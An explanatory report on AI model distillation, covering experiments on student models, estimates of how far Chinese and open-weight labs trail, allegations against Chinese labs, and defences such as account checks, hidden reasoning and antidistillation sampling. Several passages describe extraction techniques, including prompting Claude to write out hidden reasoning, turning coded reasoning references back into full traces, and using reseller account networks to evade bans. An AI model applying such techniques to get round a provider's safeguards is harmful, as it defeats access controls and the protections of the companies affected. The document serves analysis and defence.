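The student probably already knew most of the arithmetic in GSM8K and made its large gain there by learning from the teachers' solutions to write out its working. Its starting score was too low to reflect a lack of ability, because Meta reported about 78% for the chat version of the same small model. On MATH, where the student had more to learn, training on the teachers' solutions raised its score by at most five points more than training on final answers alone.

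Cui and colleagues studied ordinary conversation, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, as the main student. Another model compared their answers with reference answers to 479 user requests that the student had not trained on. The untrained student won 11.9% of the comparisons and the teacher won 53.2%. Training on the teacher's text raised the student to 18.4%, and an improved version of the critic method raised it to 45.3%. So with the same access to the teacher, the better method closed about 80% of the gap instead of 16%. The student finished further behind on three other sets of questions, including one where it reached 26.6% and the teacher 49.4%.

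Conversation is easy to copy, since tone and layout influence the judge. In Hasan's experiment, distillation raised the similarity in meaning between a student model's answers and its teacher's from 0.788 to 0.862. A judge asked to pick the teacher's answer from a pair still did better than chance, especially on questions about style and technical subjects.

For a lab with a model that does research, the most relevant experiment is in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The tasks were long and covered shopping, coding, automated research, web design and a general category. While working, the student model, Qwen3.5-4B, could query a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and receive advice as text only. The researchers kept the successful attempts in which the student had queried the teacher. The student later tried the same tasks alone, and a copy of it,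 given the earlier successful attempt, graded each token the student wrote. This gave the researchers detailed grading without reading the teacher's probabilities.

After 6,400 attempts, the student's average score without help had risen from 45.3 to 59.8, while the teacher scored 80.7. In a separate comparison, a student practicing without a teacher reached 54.2, so the advice added about six points. In coding, the student improved from 27.3 to 36.7, closing less than a fifth of the gap to the teacher's 78.1. In automated research, it improved from 46.1 to 55.5, closing only a quarter of the gap to the teacher's 83.6. Practice alone lowered the research score to 38.3, which suggests that a teacher helps most where a student can't easily find good solutions by itself.

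Researchers with full access to a teacher model can combine grading and practice directly. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that this combination, with a strengthened Qwen3-8B as the teacher, raised Qwen3-4B's average score on mathematics tests from 46.3 to 59.0, compared with 56.0 for ordinary on-policy distillation.

All these student models are tiny by a lab's standards, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their gains hold at larger scales. A rival lab would start from a model with hundreds of billions of weights, which could absorb more from the teacher but would also have less left to learn. The experiments show that text is enough to pass on real skill, including some skill at long tasks, but they can't show how many months a leading competitor would save.

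Epoch AI estimates from several cases, including small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that distillation could let a lab reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute. It doubts that the saving is as large as tenfold, which is roughly the compute disadvantage that many Chinese labs face. It calls the evidence patchy, and the savings vary enormously between benchmarks.

The data needed to distil a model is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. At the $20 per million tokens that Willison's comparison implies for Claude Opus 5.5, that much output would cost $80,000, and 25 times as much would cost $2 million. Hidden reasoning would add to the cost if the lab charges for it. These sums are small for a company trying to catch up with a model that cost billions to develop. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) write in *Lossless Anti-Distillation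 Sampling* that copying one skill typically takes far fewer requests than copying a model's general ability, because every request can target that skill. A rival that wanted only the ability to do AI research could concentrate its requests in the same way.

### What limits a copier

A student can learn only as much as its own base model allows. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI compares the results:

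| Model | Active weights | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

"Active" weights are those that a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more in total. The largest student came close to the teacher, while the smallest fell far behind, particularly in mathematics. Extra training doesn't close the gap for a model that small. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-weight student learning from a teacher that made up to 85 model calls for each problem. Longer training and adjusting more of the student's weights didn't bring it level with the teacher, but a 4-billion-weight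 student overtook the teacher.

This limit gives little protection against other leading labs, which have their own large base models. It matters more for companies with little compute. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

Some skills also require practice that training on another model's outputs can't replace. Epoch AI, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts to reason well in many settings. A copier therefore has to build environments for that practice, such as software projects with tests that show whether a change works, and pay for the compute. DeepSeek's results suggest that the need depends on size, because a small model learned more from good examples than from practice. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model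 reached 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained on R1's outputs instead. But somebody had to train R1 with reinforcement learning first, and a lab that wants to surpass the model it copies has to do that kind of training itself.

AI research is one of the harder skills to copy in this way. Experiments can take days, and the outcome depends on judgement about which ones to run. A rival can collect the model's plans and code, but it doesn't see the tasks and rewards the lab used to train that judgement, so it would have to build substitutes. A model that is good at AI research could help build them, so this limit may weaken as models improve.

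Copying also takes time, and the copier can't start until the model is on sale. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released models every 51 days on average. The leaders would therefore probably release at least one more model during that time. They may also have used the original model for months before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after finishing its training. If a rival then took three months to copy Fable 5, the copy would arrive almost seven months after Anthropic finished training the original.

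The delay can be shorter than that if the rival already has a strong base model, because it can add the new outputs to the final stages of training instead of training a model from scratch. A lab that launches a breakthrough as soon as it is ready also gives up the head start from internal use.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most public estimates concern open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. Many of the strongest of these models come from Chinese labs. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

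Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October 2026, and that open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found the earlier GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking; the comparable gap for previous open-weight models had been six to ten months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found lags of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be preparing for the public tests, so about six months seems a safer estimate than three for how far followers trail in real work.

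The lag also varies over time. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Cloutier and colleagues think the lag varies because a leading lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out what it did and catch up. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2, which were the first reliable agents. Cloutier and colleagues say the time halves with each generation, but three generations are little evidence for a trend, and the six months for GPT-5.2 is well over half the 8.5 months for o1.

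Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leaders were at the level of a follower's present model. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. A lab with a breakthrough should care about the forward-looking gap, because that is its lead. The two gaps are similar if everyone improves steadily. But if one lab suddenly jumps ahead, its rivals may be only four months behind its previous model and much further behind its new one.

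Neither kind of gap shows how a follower caught up. Two labs can both be four months behind, one because it trained on the leader's outputs (distillation) and the other because it worked out the same ideas. Most labs probably do some of each, and also read published research and hire one another's staff. Buck and Anders suspect that many open-weight models gained a good deal from distillation. If so, the labs that built them are further behind in their methods than the models' scores suggest.

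佘 (2026) argues the other side in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese opinion column. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation, and Moonshot has credited the earlier Kimi K3's gains to its own architecture. This is some evidence of independent progress, but it doesn't rule out copying. A lab can use outputs it collected before the defences changed, the defences may not work well, and a good architecture also benefits from training on another model's answers.

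A lab deciding whether to sell a model needs to know how much sooner its rivals would catch up because of the sale. If they would take six months to match a model they can use and nine months to match one they can't, selling shortens the lab's lead by three months. Researchers can measure the first number but seldom the second. One useful clue to the second is that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. That is only a minimum, because the secrecy ended when OpenAI launched the model, and no rival had publicly matched it by then.

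## What is known about Chinese labs copying American models?

Chinese labs have almost certainly collected the outputs of American models on a large scale, and have very probably trained their models on them. Nobody outside those labs knows how much this training improved the models. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government. The two companies compete with the labs they accuse, and Anthropic has used its findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so their claims need more checking than a neutral party's would.

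### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models soon after R1 came out in January 2025. Some of the evidence dated from 2024, when security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, reports this and adds that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not publish the records, so outsiders could not check the accusation against them.

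In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in it that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that they had not added such text intentionally. Mahmood, a policy advocate who testified to Congress in April 2026, cited a DeepSeek paper as describing the use of external data to improve R1. That description is not an admission of copying OpenAI's models, since external data can come from many other sources.

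OpenAI made more specific claims on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using new methods to hide its activity. According to The News, OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees being used to get around its access restrictions, partly by sending requests through other companies' services to hide their origin. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond.

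### Anthropic's first figures

Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) eleven days after OpenAI's memo. The company said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply.

| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
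| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | The same kind of data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

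DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its methods were well designed. In some requests, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces something like the reasoning traces that Anthropic hides from customers. In other requests, it had Claude score answers against a list of criteria. Such scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

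Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. So a lab that is already copying a company's models can start collecting outputs from a new one within a day of its launch.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The labs bought access from resellers, who run large networks of false accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which makes it harder to trace traffic to a particular lab. Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems, but it published summaries rather than records. *Anthropic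 claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the accusations in *Fortune* the next day without a response from any of the three labs.

### The price of 16 million exchanges

If each exchange produced 2,000 output tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at $15 per million. On the same assumptions, MiniMax would have paid $390,000, Moonshot $102,000 and DeepSeek $4,500. (These add up to slightly more than $480,000 because the three labs' separate counts total 16.55 million exchanges.) The 32 billion tokens are eight times what Epoch AI estimates is needed to distil R1, but DeepSeek's share is less than a tenth of that estimate.

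The best-known figure for the cost of training a model is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for V3, the base model of R1. The 16 million exchanges would cost about $480,000, a twelfth as much. But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about ten thousand times the cost of the exchanges, but that money paid for work on many models. The full cost of developing one leading model is presumably somewhere between $5.6 million and $5 billion.

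American security agencies object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure leaves out the data obtained through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. At API prices, the omission hardly matters, because DeepSeek would have had to buy 37 billion tokens to raise that figure by even a tenth. The objection is stronger if it refers to the cost of producing equally good data without an American model.

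The estimate of $480,000 could easily be several times too low. Replies to coding requests are often longer than 2,000 tokens, and the customer also pays for input. An agent working on a long task typically sends back the history of its work at every step. If each request contained 20,000 input tokens at $3 per million, the input would cost $960,000, twice as much as the output. However, a reseller that uses stolen payment cards or API credentials can charge less than Anthropic.

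Even if the total is correct, it leaves out the copier's own training and the work of writing prompts and discarding bad answers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert thinks good prompts are often the hardest part to obtain, especially those that come with environments where a model can practise. For a lab thinking of selling a breakthrough, the estimate mainly shows that high prices won't keep copiers away.

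### The dispute over Kimi K3

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July he accused a single company, Moonshot, writing on X that it had covertly distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model, to build Kimi K3. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and the model's strong performance had set off a fall in American technology shares. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that Washington was threatening sanctions.

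Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to build K3. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand that it was not allowed to have. The two charges can both be true, but each weakens the other as an explanation of K3, because the more computing power Moonshot had, the less it needed Claude's outputs to build a strong model.

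Moonshot's defenders argued that K3 came out too soon after Fable 5 to have been copied from it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who put Fable 5's public release on 1 July and K3's on 15 July and joked that training a new model in 15 days would be a world record. ignacyr, a blogger, gives the gap as 37 days, which would mean that Fable 5 first came out in early June. Either gap is too short to train a model of K3's size, 2.8 trillion weights, from scratch.

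A copier would not have to start from scratch, though, so Lambert's version of the objection is more useful. Labs mainly use a teacher's outputs near the beginning of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful product. Once the student has learned a new kind of behaviour from the teacher's examples, its developers generate more examples, select the good ones and run long stretches of reinforcement learning. Outputs collected in July would have arrived too late for most of this work. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, although it could help later models. He also thinks Fable 5 is too expensive to use as a grader throughout reinforcement learning, and wouldn't help much as one because such grades are unreliable.

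China's Ministry of Commerce issued a broader denial, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry calls the American accusations baseless and cites the short interval between the models' releases. It also asserts that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, but doesn't name any.

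The dates are good evidence against the charge about Fable 5, but not against Moonshot's use of earlier Claude models. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot had made more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February. K3 came out five months later, so Moonshot had plenty of time to use them.

### The evidence from September

American officials repeated the charge about Fable 5 on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed 18 American models, including Fable 5, that Moonshot had allegedly distilled to train Kimi K2 and K3. But Kimi K2 came out in 2025, so Fable 5 cannot have contributed to it. The agencies also connected DeepSeek's R1 with a group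 of models that included Grok 4, which xAI released about six months after R1. The lists evidently cover several years and several versions of the Chinese models, and they don't show which American model improved which Chinese one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, contains the most detailed evidence so far. It accuses seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumptions of 2,000 output tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens.

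| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Cost of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | $4.5 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | $690,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | $363,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | $102,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | $12,000 |

The scale had grown since February. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a rate that would pass February's total for all three labs in under six days. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

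According to Anthropic, Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then converted the text into training examples for three versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited an API feature that returns a coded reference to Claude's hidden reasoning so that a later request can continue from it. The two labs saved these references and, in new sessions, got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning traces.

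Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over ten days, sent through 5,380 accounts. Moonshot may have wanted better answers for its customers as well as training material, so some of this traffic may not have been for distillation. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, points out that praise for those answers would partly be praise for Claude. Anyone who tests the Kimi weights on their own computers avoids this problem.

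Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a question sent outside office hours. None of the six companies that the agencies named responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the agencies' allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. But China's internet regulator has opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the investigation does not focus on Alibaba's larger campaign. The investigation doesn't prove Anthropic's allegations, but the regulator would have little reason to start one if it thought Anthropic had invented them.

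Anthropic's report fits badly with the White House's account of K3. Anthropic describes campaigns that targeted its Opus models and only one distillation case that involved Fable, in which Zhipu wanted the model's hacking ability and gave up. Anthropic is the company best placed to support the accusation against Moonshot, and it would have every reason to mention catching Moonshot distilling its best public model, but it has not done so. Moonshot could still have obtained Fable 5's outputs without Anthropic noticing, because resellers also save their customers' exchanges and sell them.

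### From collected outputs to better models

OpenAI, Anthropic and US agencies all report seeing Chinese labs collect the outputs of American models, and Anthropic traced some of this collection to named labs in several independent ways. They are very unlikely to all be wrong. Anthropic can observe the collection directly because the requests arrive on its own computers.

Anthropic has a harder time observing Chinese labs' training runs, but it has seen some of what happens in them. SenseTime, one of the seven labs, used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning traces for training its GLM models. The labs put so much work into preparing training examples that they have probably trained on at least some of them.

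Chinese models occasionally introduce themselves as Claude, which some people cite as a sign of copying. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's reasoning, because a model picks up phrases that recur in its examples. But an article in China-US Focus quotes Claude's explanation that a user may have configured Kimi wrongly or prompted it to answer that way. A model could also pick up the habit from the large amount of Claude-written text on the web. The habit is therefore only weak evidence of deliberate distillation, and it doesn't show how much a model gained.

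A lab deciding whether to sell most needs to know how much Chinese labs gain from distillation, and the evidence on this is poor. The American agencies claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic argued in February that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. In September it said that distillation had produced significant gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected, but it gave no figures for the gains.

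Lambert thinks the copied outputs do help Chinese labs, but less than they used to. A typical set of examples for the first stage of post-training has had about a million prompts, so the copied outputs could supply that stage. They are most useful when a lab enters a field where it has few good examples of its own, such as the difficult physics problems on which American models are far ahead. But labs now get much more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Researchers who build fully open models have struggled to replace older teachers with the newest ones, and a smaller model sometimes works better.

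Lambert also dismissed the labs' use of Claude in reinforcement learning because it involved very few samples. That was fair for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, but Anthropic's September totals are much harder to dismiss. Those totals still overstate the amount of training material, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task. If a coding task takes 50, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges cover about 3 million tasks, including repeated attempts and failures.

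A direct test of how much Claude's outputs helped would be to train the same base model with and without them, then give both versions the same reinforcement learning. Only the Chinese labs could run this test on their own models, and they have no reason to publish the results. The amount of output they collected doesn't show how much it helped, because outputs are so cheap that they would be worth buying even for a modest improvement.

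Copying probably explains little of R1's reasoning ability, since DeepSeek developed much of it by training the model on its own answers. Copying probably explains more of the Chinese models' progress in coding and long tasks during 2026, because the labs focused on those skills when collecting American models' outputs. It is still unlikely to explain most of that progress, because so much depends on a lab's own training. Fable 5 probably contributed almost nothing to K3, but older Claude models may well have helped.

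Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. Restricting access seems to have protected those models from distillation, though Anthropic can only report the attempts it notices.

### Are the American labs inconsistent?

Anthropic got little sympathy when it published its February findings. Lichtenberg recalled that five months earlier it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic also faced a case over collecting text from Reddit. In July, China's commerce ministry likewise called the American position a double standard. Several AI experts whom Shen quotes said that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output, so copying it isn't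 theft of intellectual property.

The labs reply that they don't object to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method, and Jacob Klein, its head of threat research, told Bloomberg that the company uses it to improve its own models. Anthropic objects to competitors who use false identities and break its terms to save development costs, and who may then undercut its prices. To defend their use of books, the American labs rely on fair use, a rule of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In 2025 a judge accepted that argument for training on books Anthropic had bought, but not for the pirated copies it had kept, which were the subject of the settlement.

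This answer is good on the fraud but less convincing on the copying itself, because writers never agreed to have their books used for training either. A lab that considers it fair to train on other people's text can't easily call it stealing when others train on its model's text. The lab does have a contractual claim, since its customers accept terms that forbid them to build competing models from the outputs. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, similarly defended distillation in July as a way of learning but thought companies should answer for breaking contracts or violating privacy.

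A contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that signed up under a false name. When Anthropic published its findings in February, it had announced no lawsuits against the three labs. Its main response was to ban the accounts and tighten its checks on new ones.

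## Can a lab sell access and still prevent copying?

A lab that sells access can make copying slower and more expensive, but it probably can't prevent it, because the useful text that customers pay for is also good training material. Labs can check their customers, watch for unusual traffic, hide the model's reasoning, alter outputs so that a model trained on them learns little, or mark outputs to prove copying later. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new measures have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. Within two months, Chinese developers were reportedly turning to Google's models instead.

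### Checking customers and watching traffic

Resellers can use false accounts to get past a lab's checks on buyers, so labs also look for suspicious patterns, such as a burst of requests, accounts that behave alike, or prompts that cover a subject more systematically than ordinary use would.

A single copier's account is hard to recognise. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic exposed in February made about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might make. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) points out that an API cannot distinguish a copier's request from an honest one. The lab has to link accounts, for example through their timing or payment details. By October Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a Chinese news report on the company's defences.

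Measures against copying also affect honest customers. Anthropic runs an automatic filter that looks for attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, and says that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%. The risk is higher for agents, which send many requests per task. If a coding task takes 50 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, about 5% of tasks will have at least one request blocked. False alarms can also outnumber correct blocks. If one request in a thousand comes from a copier and the filter catches 90% of those, a 0.1% false alarm rate means that slightly more than half of all blocked requests come from honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

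Blocking copiers also loses the lab some income, because they are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens and called the lost revenue meaningful. At Claude Opus 5.5's price, five trillion output tokens would bring in $100 million, or 0.6% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The actual loss may well be smaller, since much of an agent's traffic is cheaper input tokens. Anthropic can easily afford the loss if blocking copiers protects even a few weeks of its lead.

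### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic tested how much harder it is to copy a model when customers see only summaries of its reasoning traces. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces therefore limits copying, but how much the student still gained from the summaries depends on its score before training.

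Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't prevent copying if customers can recover it, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did by getting Claude to turn coded references back into full reasoning traces. Anthropic has since stopped API accounts created after 31 August from editing the record of a conversation. Its older models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request can reuse the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces in response. OpenAI strengthened its protections on 20 November. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from OpenAI's newest models fell from 54% to 0.2%. At that rate, a million attempts would yield 2,000 traces instead of 540,000.

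Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99% also covers only reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Copiers can still collect finished answers and code. Even a cut of this size can leave a large copier with plenty of material. At 2,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens. If all of those were reasoning tokens, the cut would leave between 3 and 30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 billion. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the figure excludes any copier it never noticed.

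Hiding a model's reasoning inconveniences honest customers. They can't see how the model reached a wrong answer, and some developers had to rewrite their software when Anthropic changed the rules.

### Making outputs teach badly

A lab could also let copiers have the text but make it poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, which changes how the teacher picks each token. The change is meant to make a student trained on the text do worse at a chosen task than one trained on ordinary text, while keeping each token one that the teacher might plausibly have written.

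The lab doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. It first measures the proxy's loss ℓ, a number that rises as the proxy gets worse at the task, such as a set of mathematics problems. For every possible next token x, the lab would like to know how much the loss would change if the proxy took one training step on that token:

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η ∇log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

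Here θ stands for the proxy's weights, p(x; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to the token, ∇log p is the direction in which to move the weights to make the token more likely, and η is the size of the step. A positive Δ means training on the token would harm the proxy.

Calculating this separately for 100,000 tokens, each time the teacher writes one, would take far too long. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate once the direction g in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest, and make a second copy of the proxy whose weights they have moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. The second copy is slightly worse at the task. They then compare the two copies:

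Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

A token gets a high value if the worsened copy gives it a higher probability than the normal copy does. Training on such a token pushes a student towards the worsened copy. For very small steps, Δ̂ equals the original Δ apart from a constant factor, and the lab gets the values for the whole vocabulary by running the proxy's two copies once each. The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to:

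exp(log p_T(x) / τ + λ Δ̂(x))

The first term is the teacher's ordinary preference, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and λΔ̂ is −0.5 for the first, +0.5 for the second and zero for the third. If τ is 1, the probabilities become about 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. The teacher now samples the second token more often than the first, because the second is worse to learn from.

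Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-weight teacher distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the defence had to work on a student it wasn't designed for. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also spoils the text by making the teacher choose unlikely tokens. Antidistillation sampling pushed the student below its score before distillation while the teacher's accuracy was still 70%. Raising the temperature enough to do the same reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

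That is a much better tradeoff, but still a bad one for a company selling its best model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports about a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy for a 40% drop in the student's. A loss that large would give customers good reason to switch to a competitor. At strong settings, they would also notice odd text in the teacher's reasoning. In one example, its reasoning about a painter's sales began with stray words and a claim that it could only handle a certain type of computer request, though it then gave the correct answer of $1,200.

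### The methods of 2026

Two later methods do less harm to customers. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher answer normally and had a second model rewrite the reasoning before the customer saw it. To find the best rewriting instruction, they had a language model propose candidates, trained proxy students on the rewritten traces, and used the instructions that harmed those students most to guide the next proposals. With the best instruction, students' accuracy fell by as much as 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH.

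The teacher became more accurate, by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. But the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, is many times larger than the 7-billion-weight teacher. A lab protecting its best model has no better model to correct it, so the lab shouldn't expect the same improvement. It would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

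Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, published in November, avoid the second model. They start from earlier research suggesting that small students gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating the teacher's style. So they change the style and try to leave the answer alone. They collected 200 pairs of responses to the same problems, one normal and one in an unhelpful style, and averaged the numbers inside the teacher as it processed each kind. The difference between the averages gives a direction v for that style. While the teacher writes, they add a little of it to the teacher's internal numbers h at a few chosen layers:

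h′ = h + α‖h‖v

The direction v has length 1, ‖h‖ is the size of the internal numbers, and α sets the strength. The four styles are informal notes, a digression into an unrelated subject, a wrong start that the teacher then corrects, and heavy jargon. The system switches styles between requests so that a copier can't easily learn to recognise a single pattern.

This lowered students' accuracy on mathematics tests by roughly 6 to 12%, much less than Ma and colleagues achieved, although the teachers and students were different. But it was fast, taking 236 seconds for twenty problems, compared with 200 normally and 719 with antidistillation sampling. The altered text also got stuck in repetition in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 10.4% with antidistillation sampling.

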